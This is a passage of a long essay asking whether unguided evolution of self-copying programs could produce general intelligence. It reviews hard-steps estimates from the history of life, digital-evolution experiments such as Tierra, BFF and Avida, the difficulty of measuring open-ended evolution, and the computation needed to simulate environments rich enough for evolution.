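The dates of evolutionary events on Earth make a hard step less likely at some points than at others. On planets where intelligence evolves, a hard step should take hundreds of millions of years. If there were seven hard steps, the chance that any particular one took no more than six million years, roughly the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, is below 1%. So if the ancestors we share with chimpanzees had everything that the last step required, that step probably wasn't hard. The last step could still have been hard if the wait for it began much earlier, perhaps when mammals and birds first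 had capable brains, and every other lineage failed to take it. With seven hard steps, the chance of a wait of 300 million years or less is about a third, so the dates can't exclude this possibility.

### Rare steps or slow planets

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. They chose four steps (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and asked how long each takes on average. They first treated every order of magnitude from a few minutes to 10^19 years as equally likely. They then accounted for the fossil dates and the fact that nobody would exist to observe a failure.

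Without the dates, the model's probability that waiting times are short enough to give a planet like ours more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence was 18%. Adding the dates reduced it to 0.03%. Most of the remaining probability was on waiting times so long that we would expect no other civilisation in the observable universe.

One part of this result is better supported than the other. The dates are evidence against quick steps, because an event that took a billion years is unlikely to be one that usually takes a hundred million. But they can't distinguish a step that takes a trillion years from one that takes a billion times longer, for the same reason that Hanson's two hardest locks look alike. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge, the extreme rarity comes from the range of waiting times they allowed at the start. If they had limited the average wait for each step to about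 four billion years, they would have found a 50% probability that a planet's chance of producing intelligence is better than 10%. They consider that limit unrealistically low, and it would be hard to defend for the origin of life.

The model also assumes that a step's chance of happening was the same every year once the previous step was complete. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the Earth was unsuitable for most of the steps for most of its history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's atmospheric oxygen, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years. Complex cells needed far less, but even that may not have been present until more than two billion years after the Earth formed. On this account, humans evolved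 late because the Earth took a long time to become habitable for them, and evolution may have been quick once it was.

A step is usually considered hard because it seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. The first organisms to make a change may occupy the niche and keep out later ones. Or a change may have happened several times, with only one set of descendants surviving. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it separately within the last 140 million years. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

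Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their alternative makes intelligence likely only if the changes in the planet were likely too. Oxygen came from photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis or the later rise in oxygen was improbable, intelligence was still improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which intelligence had to wait for oxygen and then for vertebrates on land. Faster steps became more plausible, but the model still gave over 60% probability to a planet's chance of producing intelligence being less than one in 10^12.

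In Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that each major change might have been possible only once the environment allowed it. He objects that this doesn't explain why the gaps between the changes are similar to one another and to the time the Earth has left. The gaps average 0.84 billion years in the list that Mills and colleagues examine, which runs from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*.

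That regularity is weak evidence, partly because researchers have used even spacing as a criterion for choosing the steps. The gaps are also more even than hard steps would usually produce. Random steps should leave gaps that vary by nearly as much as their average length, but these vary by less than half of it. The time left is harder to dismiss, but it is a single number that climate researchers keep revising.

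A mixture of the two accounts seems more likely than either alone, and it would reduce the number of hard steps. If people became possible 400 million years ago and will remain possible for another 1.1 billion, we arrived 27% of the way through the window. That timing fits one hard step well enough. If there were two, only 7% of the planets that produced people within the window would have done so this early.

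### The steps that matter for evolving code

A programmer can skip most of the proposed hard steps, such as the origin of life, photosynthesis and complex cells. If those were the steps that required luck, intelligent life could be rare in the galaxy, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest, without this being evidence against artificial evolution. Programs also don't need an atmosphere, so they could avoid the wait for a suitable one that Mills and colleagues describe.

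The remaining stretch runs from the first nervous systems to people. If human intelligence was the last of seven hard steps, and the other six fell at random in the previous 4.5 billion years, then on average 0.8 of those six would fall in the 600 million years since animals appeared. There would be a 42% chance that none did and a 97% chance that no more than two did. A programmer who could start with the equivalent of an early animal would then probably face one to three hard steps, including the last.

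*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) gives a reason to distrust such counts. If disasters sometimes undo a step, and harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps will cluster towards the present. The growth in complexity over the last 500 million years could then include hard steps that nobody has recognised. Shulman and Bostrom also considered disasters but thought that, at plausible rates, they would make little difference, because a longer interval also gives each step more chances to happen.

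Convergent evolution is most informative about the path from a worm's nervous system to flexible learning and tool use. These abilities evolved separately in octopuses, crows and elephants, so the path is unlikely to contain an enormous fluke, provided that the worm's nervous system wasn't one itself. There is some reason to think it wasn't, at least for someone working with computers. Solé and Seoane point out that simple model neurons, which switch on when their combined input passes a threshold, can form any logic circuit. They add that the gene networks that control cells respond to thresholds in much the same way, so the principle evolved in more than one material. Real neurons may have other important properties that these models leave out.

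The history of life therefore gives moderate support to premise (2) for a search that begins with something as capable of further evolution as an early animal. It gives the premise much less support for a search that begins with a short program that can only copy itself. Such a program lets the experimenter skip the origin of life, but it has none of what three billion years of evolution had built into the first animals. The fossil record does not show how long programs would take to evolve the equivalent, or whether they would do so at all.

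## Experiments with self-replicating programs

Researchers have been evolving digital organisms since 1953, so there is direct evidence about what self-copying code does when left to run. The experiments differ in how much the experimenters supply. In some, they only set the rules of a small world. In others, they also write the first organism, choose tasks and reward the programs that solve them.

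### Barricelli's numbers

Before he debated the mathematicians at the Wistar symposium, Nils Barricelli had spent years evolving numbers on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which had about five kilobytes of memory. The numbers occupied a row of up to 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. In each generation, every number copies itself along the row by a distance equal to its value, so a 3 in cell 10 copies itself into cell 13. If cell 13 already holds a 5, the 3 also copies itself five cells from where it started, into cell 15. When different numbers would land in the same cell, a collision rule either leaves the cell empty or writes a new number there, which acts as a mutation.

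A number on its own makes one copy per generation and leaves nothing in its old position, so it moves without multiplying. It can multiply only if it lands among other numbers. Groups of numbers that helped one another copy therefore spread along the row, and Barricelli thought of them as organisms. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the system and reports that he found parasites, which could copy themselves only near a host, and other organisms that repaired themselves after damage or exchanged segments.

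In Barricelli's largest experiments, which lasted up to 5,000 generations, a single simple organism eventually took over and the row began to repeat itself, which he called "organized homogeneity". He reported that the row kept changing for longer if he used different collision rules in different places, or ran several rows in parallel and occasionally swapped segments between them. The reruns that Ashford and colleagues show last about 500 generations at most, which is too short to tell whether these changes prevent organized homogeneity or only delay it.

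### Tierra

In Tierra, a system the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, the organisms were programs. Ray wrote the first program by hand, with 80 instructions. It only copied itself into a shared memory, with occasional errors. As the memory filled, the system deleted the oldest programs. The first program's descendants competed for processor time and memory, and according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), they evolved both parasitism and symbiosis.

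A typical Tierran parasite had 45 instructions. It had lost its copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and some evolved ways to capture the parasites' processor time. Programs that could copy themselves unaided also became much shorter, down to 22 instructions, because a shorter program takes less time to copy.

Parasites had an advantage because memory was full of other programs' copying code, which they could use. Ray had not planned for parasitism or rewarded it, so Tierra is good evidence that unguided evolution can produce new adaptations in code. But longer runs produced nothing comparable to the first parasites, and the programs tended to get shorter, which is the opposite of what general intelligence would seem to need.

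### Replicators from random code

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether a self-replicating program could arise without anyone writing it. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions, which move two pointers, change or copy a single byte, or form loops. All other bytes do nothing. In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program and separates the halves. Instructions can overwrite any part of the joined program, so programs can rewrite themselves and each other.

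Replicators took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most of them arose because programs rewrote one another, not through mutation or luck in the starting code. Takeovers were about as common with mutation switched off. A replicator present at the start would have time to spread in 128 rounds, but replicators took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs of that length.

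Two of the same researchers later helped to weaken that conclusion. A takeover is a poor sign of when replicators first appear, because most die out. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted one hand-written replicator in a random soup, it took over only 22% of the time within 128 rounds. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests each program directly, and compared the soup with simply generating programs at random:

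| Source of the programs | Programs tested, on average, before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5 × 10^6 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 2.9 × 10^7 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 × 10^6 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 4.5 × 10^5 |
| The same, with the byte 64 counted as an instruction | 9.4 × 10^4 |

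Interactions found replicators about six times as fast as uniform random sampling, but sampling that favoured instructions was ten times as fast as interactions. The byte 64 helps because it lets a program start with its pointers at the same place in each half of the pair. Including it made sampling about 50 times as fast as the soup by these counts, though Knierim and colleagues report a factor of 25. They concluded that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to search in BFF. However, a replicator needs interaction to spread once it exists.

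The experiment provides little evidence about evolution's ability to find rare things, because BFF replicators aren't very rare. About one in 29 million random programs is a replicator, which is roughly the chance of calling 25 coin tosses in a row correctly.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where replicators are harder to find. The shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a variant of the language. No replicators arose in either version, even after billions of executions, although a planted one often took over. If all 25 bytes had to be right, the chance of producing them at random would be one in 10^60. The real odds must be better, since other replicators are possible, but selection can't help until something copies itself. The choice of language can therefore determine whether evolution begins.

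Once replicators exist, they keep evolving for a while. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with the instruction set of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The first replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time. Later ones replaced them by using an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and several kinds sometimes coexisted. But the replicators improved at copying, and nothing in the soup gave an advantage to any other ability.

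Limited resources can create other selection pressures. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), random programs had a single energy budget for running, interacting and copying. Replicators arose and settled into strategies that did not destroy their partners, even when programs had to earn their energy by working together on tasks set by the experimenters.

### Programs that copy and calculate

Barricelli had already seen that his organisms needed something to do. He said that "we must give the genes some toy bricks to play with". When organisms competed for the same cell, he had them play a simple game called TacTix, and the winner got to reproduce. Over the generations, the organisms played better.

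*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in July, combined this idea with replicators that arise from random code. The experiment started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided equally among 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial, such as 2n or n² + n, and a program had to calculate that polynomial's value for whole numbers n from 0 to 15. The Z80 can't multiply in a single instruction, so the harder polynomials require loops.

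A program's only reward for right answers on three random inputs was being up to about three times as likely to interact with a neighbour. The computer never copied programs itself, so a program that could calculate but not copy would soon be overwritten by one that could copy. In one interaction in twenty, a program's partner came from anywhere in the population instead of next door, which let code move between niches.

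Copying and calculating evolved together in the same programs. The earliest successful replicators were chains of instructions that filled all 32 bytes, leaving no room for arithmetic. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Replicators based on the block-copy instruction then took over. They needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose. Block-copy replicators also replaced the chains when there were no tasks, but more slowly. Some programs evolved to skip the copying step while the computer was testing them, which saved time and gave them more interactions.

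The connections between niches mattered more than the size of the population. Cicala and colleagues also ran each task separately with all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in a niche, and these populations solved at most the 15 simplest tasks. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. The connected niches also solved quadratic and cubic polynomials, because a program that had evolved a useful loop for one task could spread into a niche with a harder one. With no exchange between niches, nothing beyond linear polynomials evolved, and with too much exchange the harder solutions became rare again.

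The useful order of tasks was not obvious beforehand, and an experimenter could guess it wrong. Populations that Cicala and colleagues trained on a sequence beginning with n, n² and n³ did worse on quadratics and cubics than populations trained on a sequence beginning with 2n and n² + n. The second sequence followed the routes that programs had taken between niches.

Programs solved more of the hard tasks when they did not have to evolve copying. When the computer copied them automatically, they solved quadratic tasks in over 96% of runs on average, against roughly 50 to 60% when they had to evolve copying. They solved cubic tasks in 21 to 31% of runs, against 4 to 7%. Built-in copying is reliable and leaves all 32 bytes free for the calculation. Self-replication lets evolution proceed without an experimenter, but here it made the search for hard solutions less effective.

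Cicala and colleagues attributed a ceiling on complexity to the 32-byte limit and the programs' inability to solve tasks jointly. The ceiling was higher than the main experiment suggests. When the researchers doubled the number of niches and added harder polynomials, a 32-byte program evolved that calculated n⁶ + n² + n by repeatedly reusing one multiplication loop. The programs may therefore have stopped at cubics in the main experiment partly because it included no harder tasks.

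### Avida and the value of easy rewards

Avida gives programs still more help. It starts with a hand-written ancestor, has a built-in instruction for copying, and gives extra processor time to programs that perform particular calculations, so those programs copy themselves faster.

In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. They rewarded programs for performing nine logical functions. The hardest, EQU, checks whether two inputs match bit by bit. The programs could build all nine functions from one basic operation, but the shortest known program for EQU needed 19 instructions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the simpler functions also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when only EQU did.

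The experiments by Lenski and colleagues answer part of the old worry that selection can't assemble complicated code. It can when useful intermediates exist, even though some of the mutations that led to the logic function EQU were harmful at first. But the researchers decided which intermediates to reward, and unguided evolution doesn't have that help.

### How to tell that evolution has stalled

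These systems seem to reach a plateau, where they stop producing new kinds of adaptation or greater complexity. This plateau is hard to confirm, because random mutation keeps producing new genomes even in a population that isn't adapting.

In 1992, Mark Bedau introduced a way to separate adaptation from this noise. The experimenter records how long each component of the population, such as a gene, persists and compares the result with a "shadow" run without selection. Components that persist longer than they would by chance are probably useful. In 1997, Bedau and colleagues applied such measures and found that adaptive activity kept increasing in the fossil record but not in the two artificial systems they tested.

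Geb, a virtual world created by Alastair Channon, is the main disputed case. Its creatures have evolving neural networks for brains, and no score determines which of them reproduce. Geb passed the most demanding version of Bedau's test. However, *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) says that creatures in such worlds learned to chase each other or grow faster, but little else of interest seemed to happen. It adds that anyone watching could see that the systems were "still a far cry from nature".

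They thought that evolutionary algorithms in general, even the most sophisticated, "run out of steam pretty fast", but they did not think this was inevitable. They argued that few researchers had worked on the problem, and that the process that produced brains might be simpler to program than a brain.

Stanley and colleagues accept that rejecting a numerical test because the result looks dull may be partly subjective. They point out that gears on a bicycle are an innovation only if there are hills and people want to climb them. But researchers have not agreed on a better test. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers do not fully agree on what open-ended evolution is, and that some measures make sense only in Avida. According to *TerraLingua* (2026), most definitions require researchers to decide in advance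 what to measure, although an open-ended system should produce kinds of novelty that nobody anticipated.

Whether evolution has stopped in a run can depend on how it is defined. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, studied coloured structures on a square grid. The computer repeatedly picks two occupied cells at random and scores the structure each belongs to, using a hash function, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same structure. The higher-scoring structure then copies itself, with errors, over the other. On grids up to about 300 cells wide, structures stayed at two or three cells on average for 20,000 steps, while the number of different patterns kept rising. Evolution was therefore continuing by a definition based on novelty, but had stopped almost immediately by one based on size.

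Self-replication isn't a reliable sign of continuing novelty either. Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, tested all 262,144 rules for a family of cellular automata, which are grids where each cell switches on or off according to its own state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. Patterns multiplied under 7.69% of the rules. Yin estimated that 1.56% of the rules have replicators that usually fail if one cell is deleted, which shows that the copying depends on their structure. Whether a rule let patterns multiply had almost no correlation (−0.002) with an existing score for visual novelty, which is based on how an image-recognition model describes pictures of each run.

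That score measures how varied the pictures look, which may have little to do with adaptation. Yin's classification also depends on how long the rules run. In a sample of rules that the first screening had rejected, about two-thirds passed the same test when Yin ran them for twice as long. Yin's result is still a reason not to assume that endless invention will follow once replicators appear, as they did in the BFF soup.

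### Possible causes of the plateau

The simplest explanation is that the experiments are too small. In the study by Cicala and colleagues, each round involves about 150,000 pairs of programs, with up to four executions of 512 instructions per pair, or at most 3 × 10^14 instructions over a million rounds. An instruction isn't the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters here because the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is more than twenty-six orders of magnitude larger.

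But there is evidence that making a system larger is not enough. The single-task populations in Cicala and colleagues' study were 32 times the size of a niche but did worse. Channon reported in 2019 that the maximum individual complexity in Geb levelled off when he enlarged only the world or only the limit on neurons per creature. It kept rising when he enlarged both, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their size. Each tenfold enlargement therefore added about the same amount of complexity, so twenty such increases would require a world 10^20 times as large.

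Horiguchi and Sayama found a more abrupt effect of scale. When the grid was more than about 300 cells wide, one structure often kept growing until it filled around 65% of the space. This happened because the computer chose competitors by picking occupied cells at random, so a structure with more cells entered more contests and had more chances to copy itself. On small grids, growing structures lost whatever extended past the edge. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges so that nothing was cut off, the runaway growth happened in 29 of 30 runs, even on grids only 200 cells wide. Larger grids did produce something new, but it was the dominance of a single structure whose size had little to do with its score.

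A second possibility is that these worlds are too closed. Their rules don't change, nothing enters from outside, and the programs can do little to their surroundings except overwrite one another. Barricelli's mixed collision rules and the connected niches are some evidence for this. Horiguchi and Sayama also found more variety when they made competition less predictable. If each structure has a fixed score, one type tends to dominate, but if the winner sometimes depends on the pairing, as in rock-paper-scissors, no type can beat all the others. The number of patterns was highest when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all of them did, structures stayed small and simple.

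A fixed list of tasks would also explain some plateaus. An Avida program that performs all nine functions can improve only by performing them more efficiently. The evolution of the n⁶ solver suggests that a longer list lets evolution go further. But Tierra and Barricelli's numbers stalled without any list of tasks, so fixed tasks can't be the whole explanation. A person would also still have to write the longer list, unless the environment can generate new challenges by itself.

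Tasks can even prevent progress by rewarding the wrong things. Stanley and colleagues describe experiments with novelty search, an algorithm that selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, regardless of how well they perform. Simulated two-legged robots evolved by novelty search walked better on average than robots selected for walking. Selection for distance walked would discard a strange way of falling, even though it may lead to a good way of walking. Novelty search is still directed, because people choose how to measure whether two behaviours differ.

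The remaining explanation is that digital evolution lacks major transitions, in which separate replicators combine into a larger individual that reproduces as a unit. For example, the cells of animals and plants arose when one kind of cell absorbed another, and animals are collections of such cells. Ashford and colleagues argue that systems like Tierra and Avida generally lack a mechanism for major transitions, since their organisms don't form lasting partnerships that become new kinds of organism.

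So far, letting replicators combine has not been enough to keep evolution going. Barricelli's world allowed it and stalled anyway. In Hash Chemistry, structures of any size can compete and copy themselves, but the very large ones took over by occupying space and did not acquire new abilities. Knierim and colleagues tested a related idea in BFF by cancelling interactions that assembled code from too many previously copied pieces. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over. Combining parts was therefore unnecessary for a first replicator to appear, though it may be necessary for anything much more complicated.

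No experiment has confirmed any of these explanations by removing the supposed cause and showing that new kinds of adaptation then keep appearing for as long as the system runs. The explanations could also all be true, in which case removing one cause would leave the others still limiting adaptation.

### Whether early results mislead

The opposite view is that some of the plateaus aren't real. In 2018, Michael Wiser and colleagues described a "boundedness illusion," in which a system that can keep evolving appears to be approaching a limit because researchers haven't watched it for long enough.

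Part of their case comes from twelve populations of *E. coli* that Lenski's laboratory has been growing since 1988. The bacteria's fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. A hyperbola and a power law both fit that pattern, but a hyperbola approaches a ceiling, while a power law keeps rising without limit, though at a decreasing rate. In 2013, Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted both curves to data from the first 20,000 generations. The power law predicted the next 30,000 generations well, but the hyperbola's predictions were too low.

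A hyperbola fitted to early data can suggest a limit on fitness that doesn't exist. Suppose fitness after t generations is (1 + t/200)^0.1, which grows without limit. It is 1.27 after 2,000 generations and 1.48 after 10,000. A hyperbola that starts at 1 and passes through both points levels off at about 1.60, so a researcher who stopped at generation 10,000 might conclude that evolution was nearly finished. But fitness would pass that level at around generation 21,500 and reach 1.74 by generation 50,000.

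The complaint about the plateau is that nothing new appears, and rising fitness alone doesn't show otherwise. But after more than 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. Citrate had been in the flasks from the beginning. Stopping the experiment after 30,000 generations would have meant missing its most striking adaptation.

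This is a good reason not to infer a permanent limit from a short digital run. It is a weaker reason to expect programs to do the same, because the bacteria began with genes that had been evolving for billions of years. They already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, and the crucial mutation switched it on when oxygen was present. A newly evolved replicator of 32 or 64 bytes has no such unused abilities.

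The reply also supports the claim that blind evolution could work more than it supports the claim that anyone could run it for enough generations. On the curve in the example, fitness has no upper limit, but each doubling of fitness multiplies the total number of generations required by about a thousand (2^10 is 1,024).

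## The environments evolution had and what could replace them

The worlds in those experiments contained little besides the programs themselves, which may be one reason the experiments stalled. Life on Earth evolved in far richer surroundings, which nobody had to simulate.

The laws of physics were the same everywhere and in every generation, so an adaptation that worked once kept working. The physical world also always had more detail for evolution to exploit. Bats could evolve sonar because sound already echoed, whereas in a simulation sound echoes only if a programmer programs it to.

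Organisms also had to deal with one another. When a predator gets faster, its prey face a new problem even if the landscape stays the same. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, credit this kind of competition with the vast complexity of life on Earth. Some organisms also changed the world in lasting ways, as when photosynthesis added oxygen to the air that animals later needed. Such changes, which biologists call niche construction, alter what selection favours in later generations. Earth's many habitats had partial barriers between them, so populations could diverge and later mix, much as code spread between the connected niches in the study by Cicala and colleagues.

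### What counting neurons leaves out

Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems. Sempere objected in 2022 that neurons respond to stimuli, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating the world that provides them. Training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, likewise required simulating the board as well as running the network. A Go board takes almost no computation, but a world with weather, soil and other animals might take more than all the brains in it.

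How much this matters depends on the size of the addition. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, said that an extra 10% would be within the estimate's precision, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster.

In the same year, Jennifer Lin wrote *a review of the bio anchors report*, which raised a broader version of the problem. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, Lin thought that a rerun would need at least three things besides simulated neurons:

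- a complex environment that resembles the Earth over the course of evolution;
- a space of possible brain designs that includes the ones evolution explored;
- a way to connect those brains to the environment, such as simulated bodies with senses and limbs, so that a better brain helps its owner survive.

Lin didn't expect the environment to hold up progress in AI, given how good virtual reality already was, but thought running the environment could take a significant fraction of the total computation.

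The space of designs may be harder to provide. Brains have a complicated mixture of forward and feedback connections, and their structure changes during life. Nobody knows how to specify a space that contains such designs and is small enough to search, so the chosen space might leave out general intelligence or be too large for the search to find it. A commenter who disagreed with Lin thought even a 5% chance of this problem was generous, given the history of AI progress. The commenter guessed that Cotra would say 10% and Lin 50%, and attributed the difference to intuition.

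The programming language determines which self-replicating programs can exist and, like an animal's body, what they can sense and change.

### The cost of a world

Sempere suggested finding the least detailed world that might produce intelligent life, then calculating how much computation it would take. The low benchmark was Minecraft, a video game about digging and building in a world made of blocks. The game's recommended hardware performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the game for the roughly 10^16 seconds over which nervous systems evolved would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

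They also considered a supercomputer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere. Running for 10^16 seconds at its peak speed of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, it would perform 4 × 10^29 FLOP. But it could simulate a day of weather in 25 minutes, using about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, so simulating 10^16 seconds of weather would take only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as the estimate for Minecraft. That is ten times the computation used in the largest known training run, but negligible next to 10^41 FLOP.

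These figures are too low for a world full of animals. One copy of Minecraft serves a few players, and the atmospheric model has no organisms. If every plot of the Earth's surface ten metres square had its own Minecraft computer, the 5 × 10^12 computers would together perform 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, a quarter of what Cotra's nematodes perform. The anchor would rise by only 25%. But each plot would contain an average of 200 million worms, leaving 2,500 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's soil, food and neighbours. If every worm needed surroundings as detailed as a whole Minecraft world, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

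A blogger called Meandering Moose proposed a much more demanding standard in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. When a person learns, the brain is what improves, so it makes sense to count the brain's computation. But evolution improves DNA, and a heart or a gut can matter to an animal's survival as much as its neurons do. The post therefore counts every atom. It allows 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one operation per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^60 FLOP. (The post gives 10^70, but its own inputs multiply to 10^60, the figure that Ahuja and Schmidt use.)

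| World | FLOP over 10^16 seconds | Multiple of the evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^-14 |
| Atmospheric supercomputer at peak speed | 4 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| One Minecraft per ten-metre plot | 2.5 × 10^40 | 0.25 |
| One Minecraft per nematode | 5 × 10^48 | 5 × 10^7 |
| One operation per atom per second | 10^60 | 10^19 |

A real molecular simulation would need far more than 10^60 FLOP, because such simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), which would add at least fifteen orders of magnitude. Even 10^60 FLOP is at least a hundred million times more than a billion years of sunlight could power at Landauer's limit. But the argument about DNA doesn't show that evolving intelligence requires this much detail. Selection favors a gut because it provides energy, and a programmer can represent that energy with a single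 number.

Ahuja and Schmidt had planned to narrow this range but gave up after about twenty hours. They found it hard to express the real environment in FLOP because nature didn't produce it by performing operations. They could measure existing simulations instead, but didn't know how the computation would grow with many more interactions. They also considered including only as much detail as human senses can perceive, but that would leave out microbes, which may have influenced how intelligence evolved. Sempere suggested a minimal world, but shrinking the world and its population would have meant estimating what evolution might have needed, whereas the evolution anchor was attractive because it measured what evolution had used.

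### A world built for the purpose

Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving would evolve intelligence more efficiently than one that closely resembled nature. Natural environments also reward very fast instincts and excellent eyesight, which an AI may not need. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, programs already worked in abstract worlds, proving theorems or playing in simple game tournaments. Giving simulated creatures robot bodies would avoid the need to simulate physics, but the robots would have to operate in real time, so repeating important evolutionary steps might take millions of years.

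This is a good reply to anyone who insists that molecules must be simulated. It helps less in defending unguided evolution, because the designer has to know which surroundings favour general intelligence. Evolution could still be unguided once the simulated world was running, but the designer would already have done some of the work by choosing those surroundings.

### Opponents and obstacle courses

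The hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues tests how much a simple world can produce. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they get no points for touching them. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders score 1 when no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers score the opposite.

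After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump in, and within another 10 million, the hiders learned to move the ramps away and lock them. The researchers expected no further strategies. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

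So competition can create a series of problems that nobody designed, in a world much simpler than nature. The resulting abilities were not very general, though. When Baker and colleagues tested the hide-and-seek agents on other tasks, involving skills such as navigation and construction, the agents learned faster or did better than untrained ones on some of them, but the differences were not drastic. Agents can also become skilled at exploiting a simplified world in ways that are useless anywhere else. For example, they could ride boxes only because the simulation let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding.

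Competing against opponents may never be enough to produce general intelligence. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argued that no amount of co-evolution on a fixed task, such as winning at Go, would produce an AI that could write poetry or invent mathematics. They thought the environment had to change too, as it does in nature, where evolution produced both tall trees and the giraffes that eat their leaves. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Organisms on Earth have always had the same basic task, leaving descendants, but what that required kept changing.

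The POET algorithm changes the obstacles along with the agents. It begins with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. When a walker does well enough on its course, the algorithm makes new versions of the course by randomly adding or enlarging gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, giving priority to unusual ones. Each walker trains on its own course, but if a walker from another course does better there, a copy of that walker replaces it.

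Wang and colleagues then took three difficult courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one. The best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, all well below the success threshold of 230, which POET's walkers had exceeded. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of hard obstacles because they lost 100 points for falling. POET's walkers had first learned useful skills on other courses. This result supports the idea that many linked habitats help, at least when each one poses a problem of suitable difficulty.

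But the first version of POET could vary only five features of the ground, each up to a fixed maximum. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that it would eventually run out of new courses and stop innovating. They replaced the five features with a neural network that could produce much more varied terrain. They also found a general way to tell whether a course was new in kind, by checking whether it changed the ranking of the walkers. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but may come first on a course with high stumps. The courses still tested only walking, so even an endless supply would not favor a walker that could do arithmetic.

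### Generated worlds

DeepMind's XLand offered more variety. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a vast set of automatically generated three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games. Each generation of agents began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks kept out of training, and people could not do those either. In 2023, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in an expanded XLand, and AdA adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did.

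The XLand results are better evidence for purpose-built worlds than the hide-and-seek results, because the agents' abilities carried over to tasks they had never seen. But those tasks came from the same generator, so the results show generality only within XLand. Writing a mathematical proof or holding a conversation would be much further from the tasks the agents trained on.

More recent systems generate worlds with neural networks instead of hand-written rules. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a text description into a world users can explore in real time. It could keep a world consistent for a few minutes. That may be long enough to train an agent on a short task, but evolution needs a world that stays consistent for many generations, so that adaptations remain useful and changes to the surroundings last. Generated worlds save designers a lot of work, but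 they don't necessarily save computation, because a large network has to produce every frame. The network also learns from recordings how the world behaves, so people supply much of the physics indirectly.

### Populations of language models

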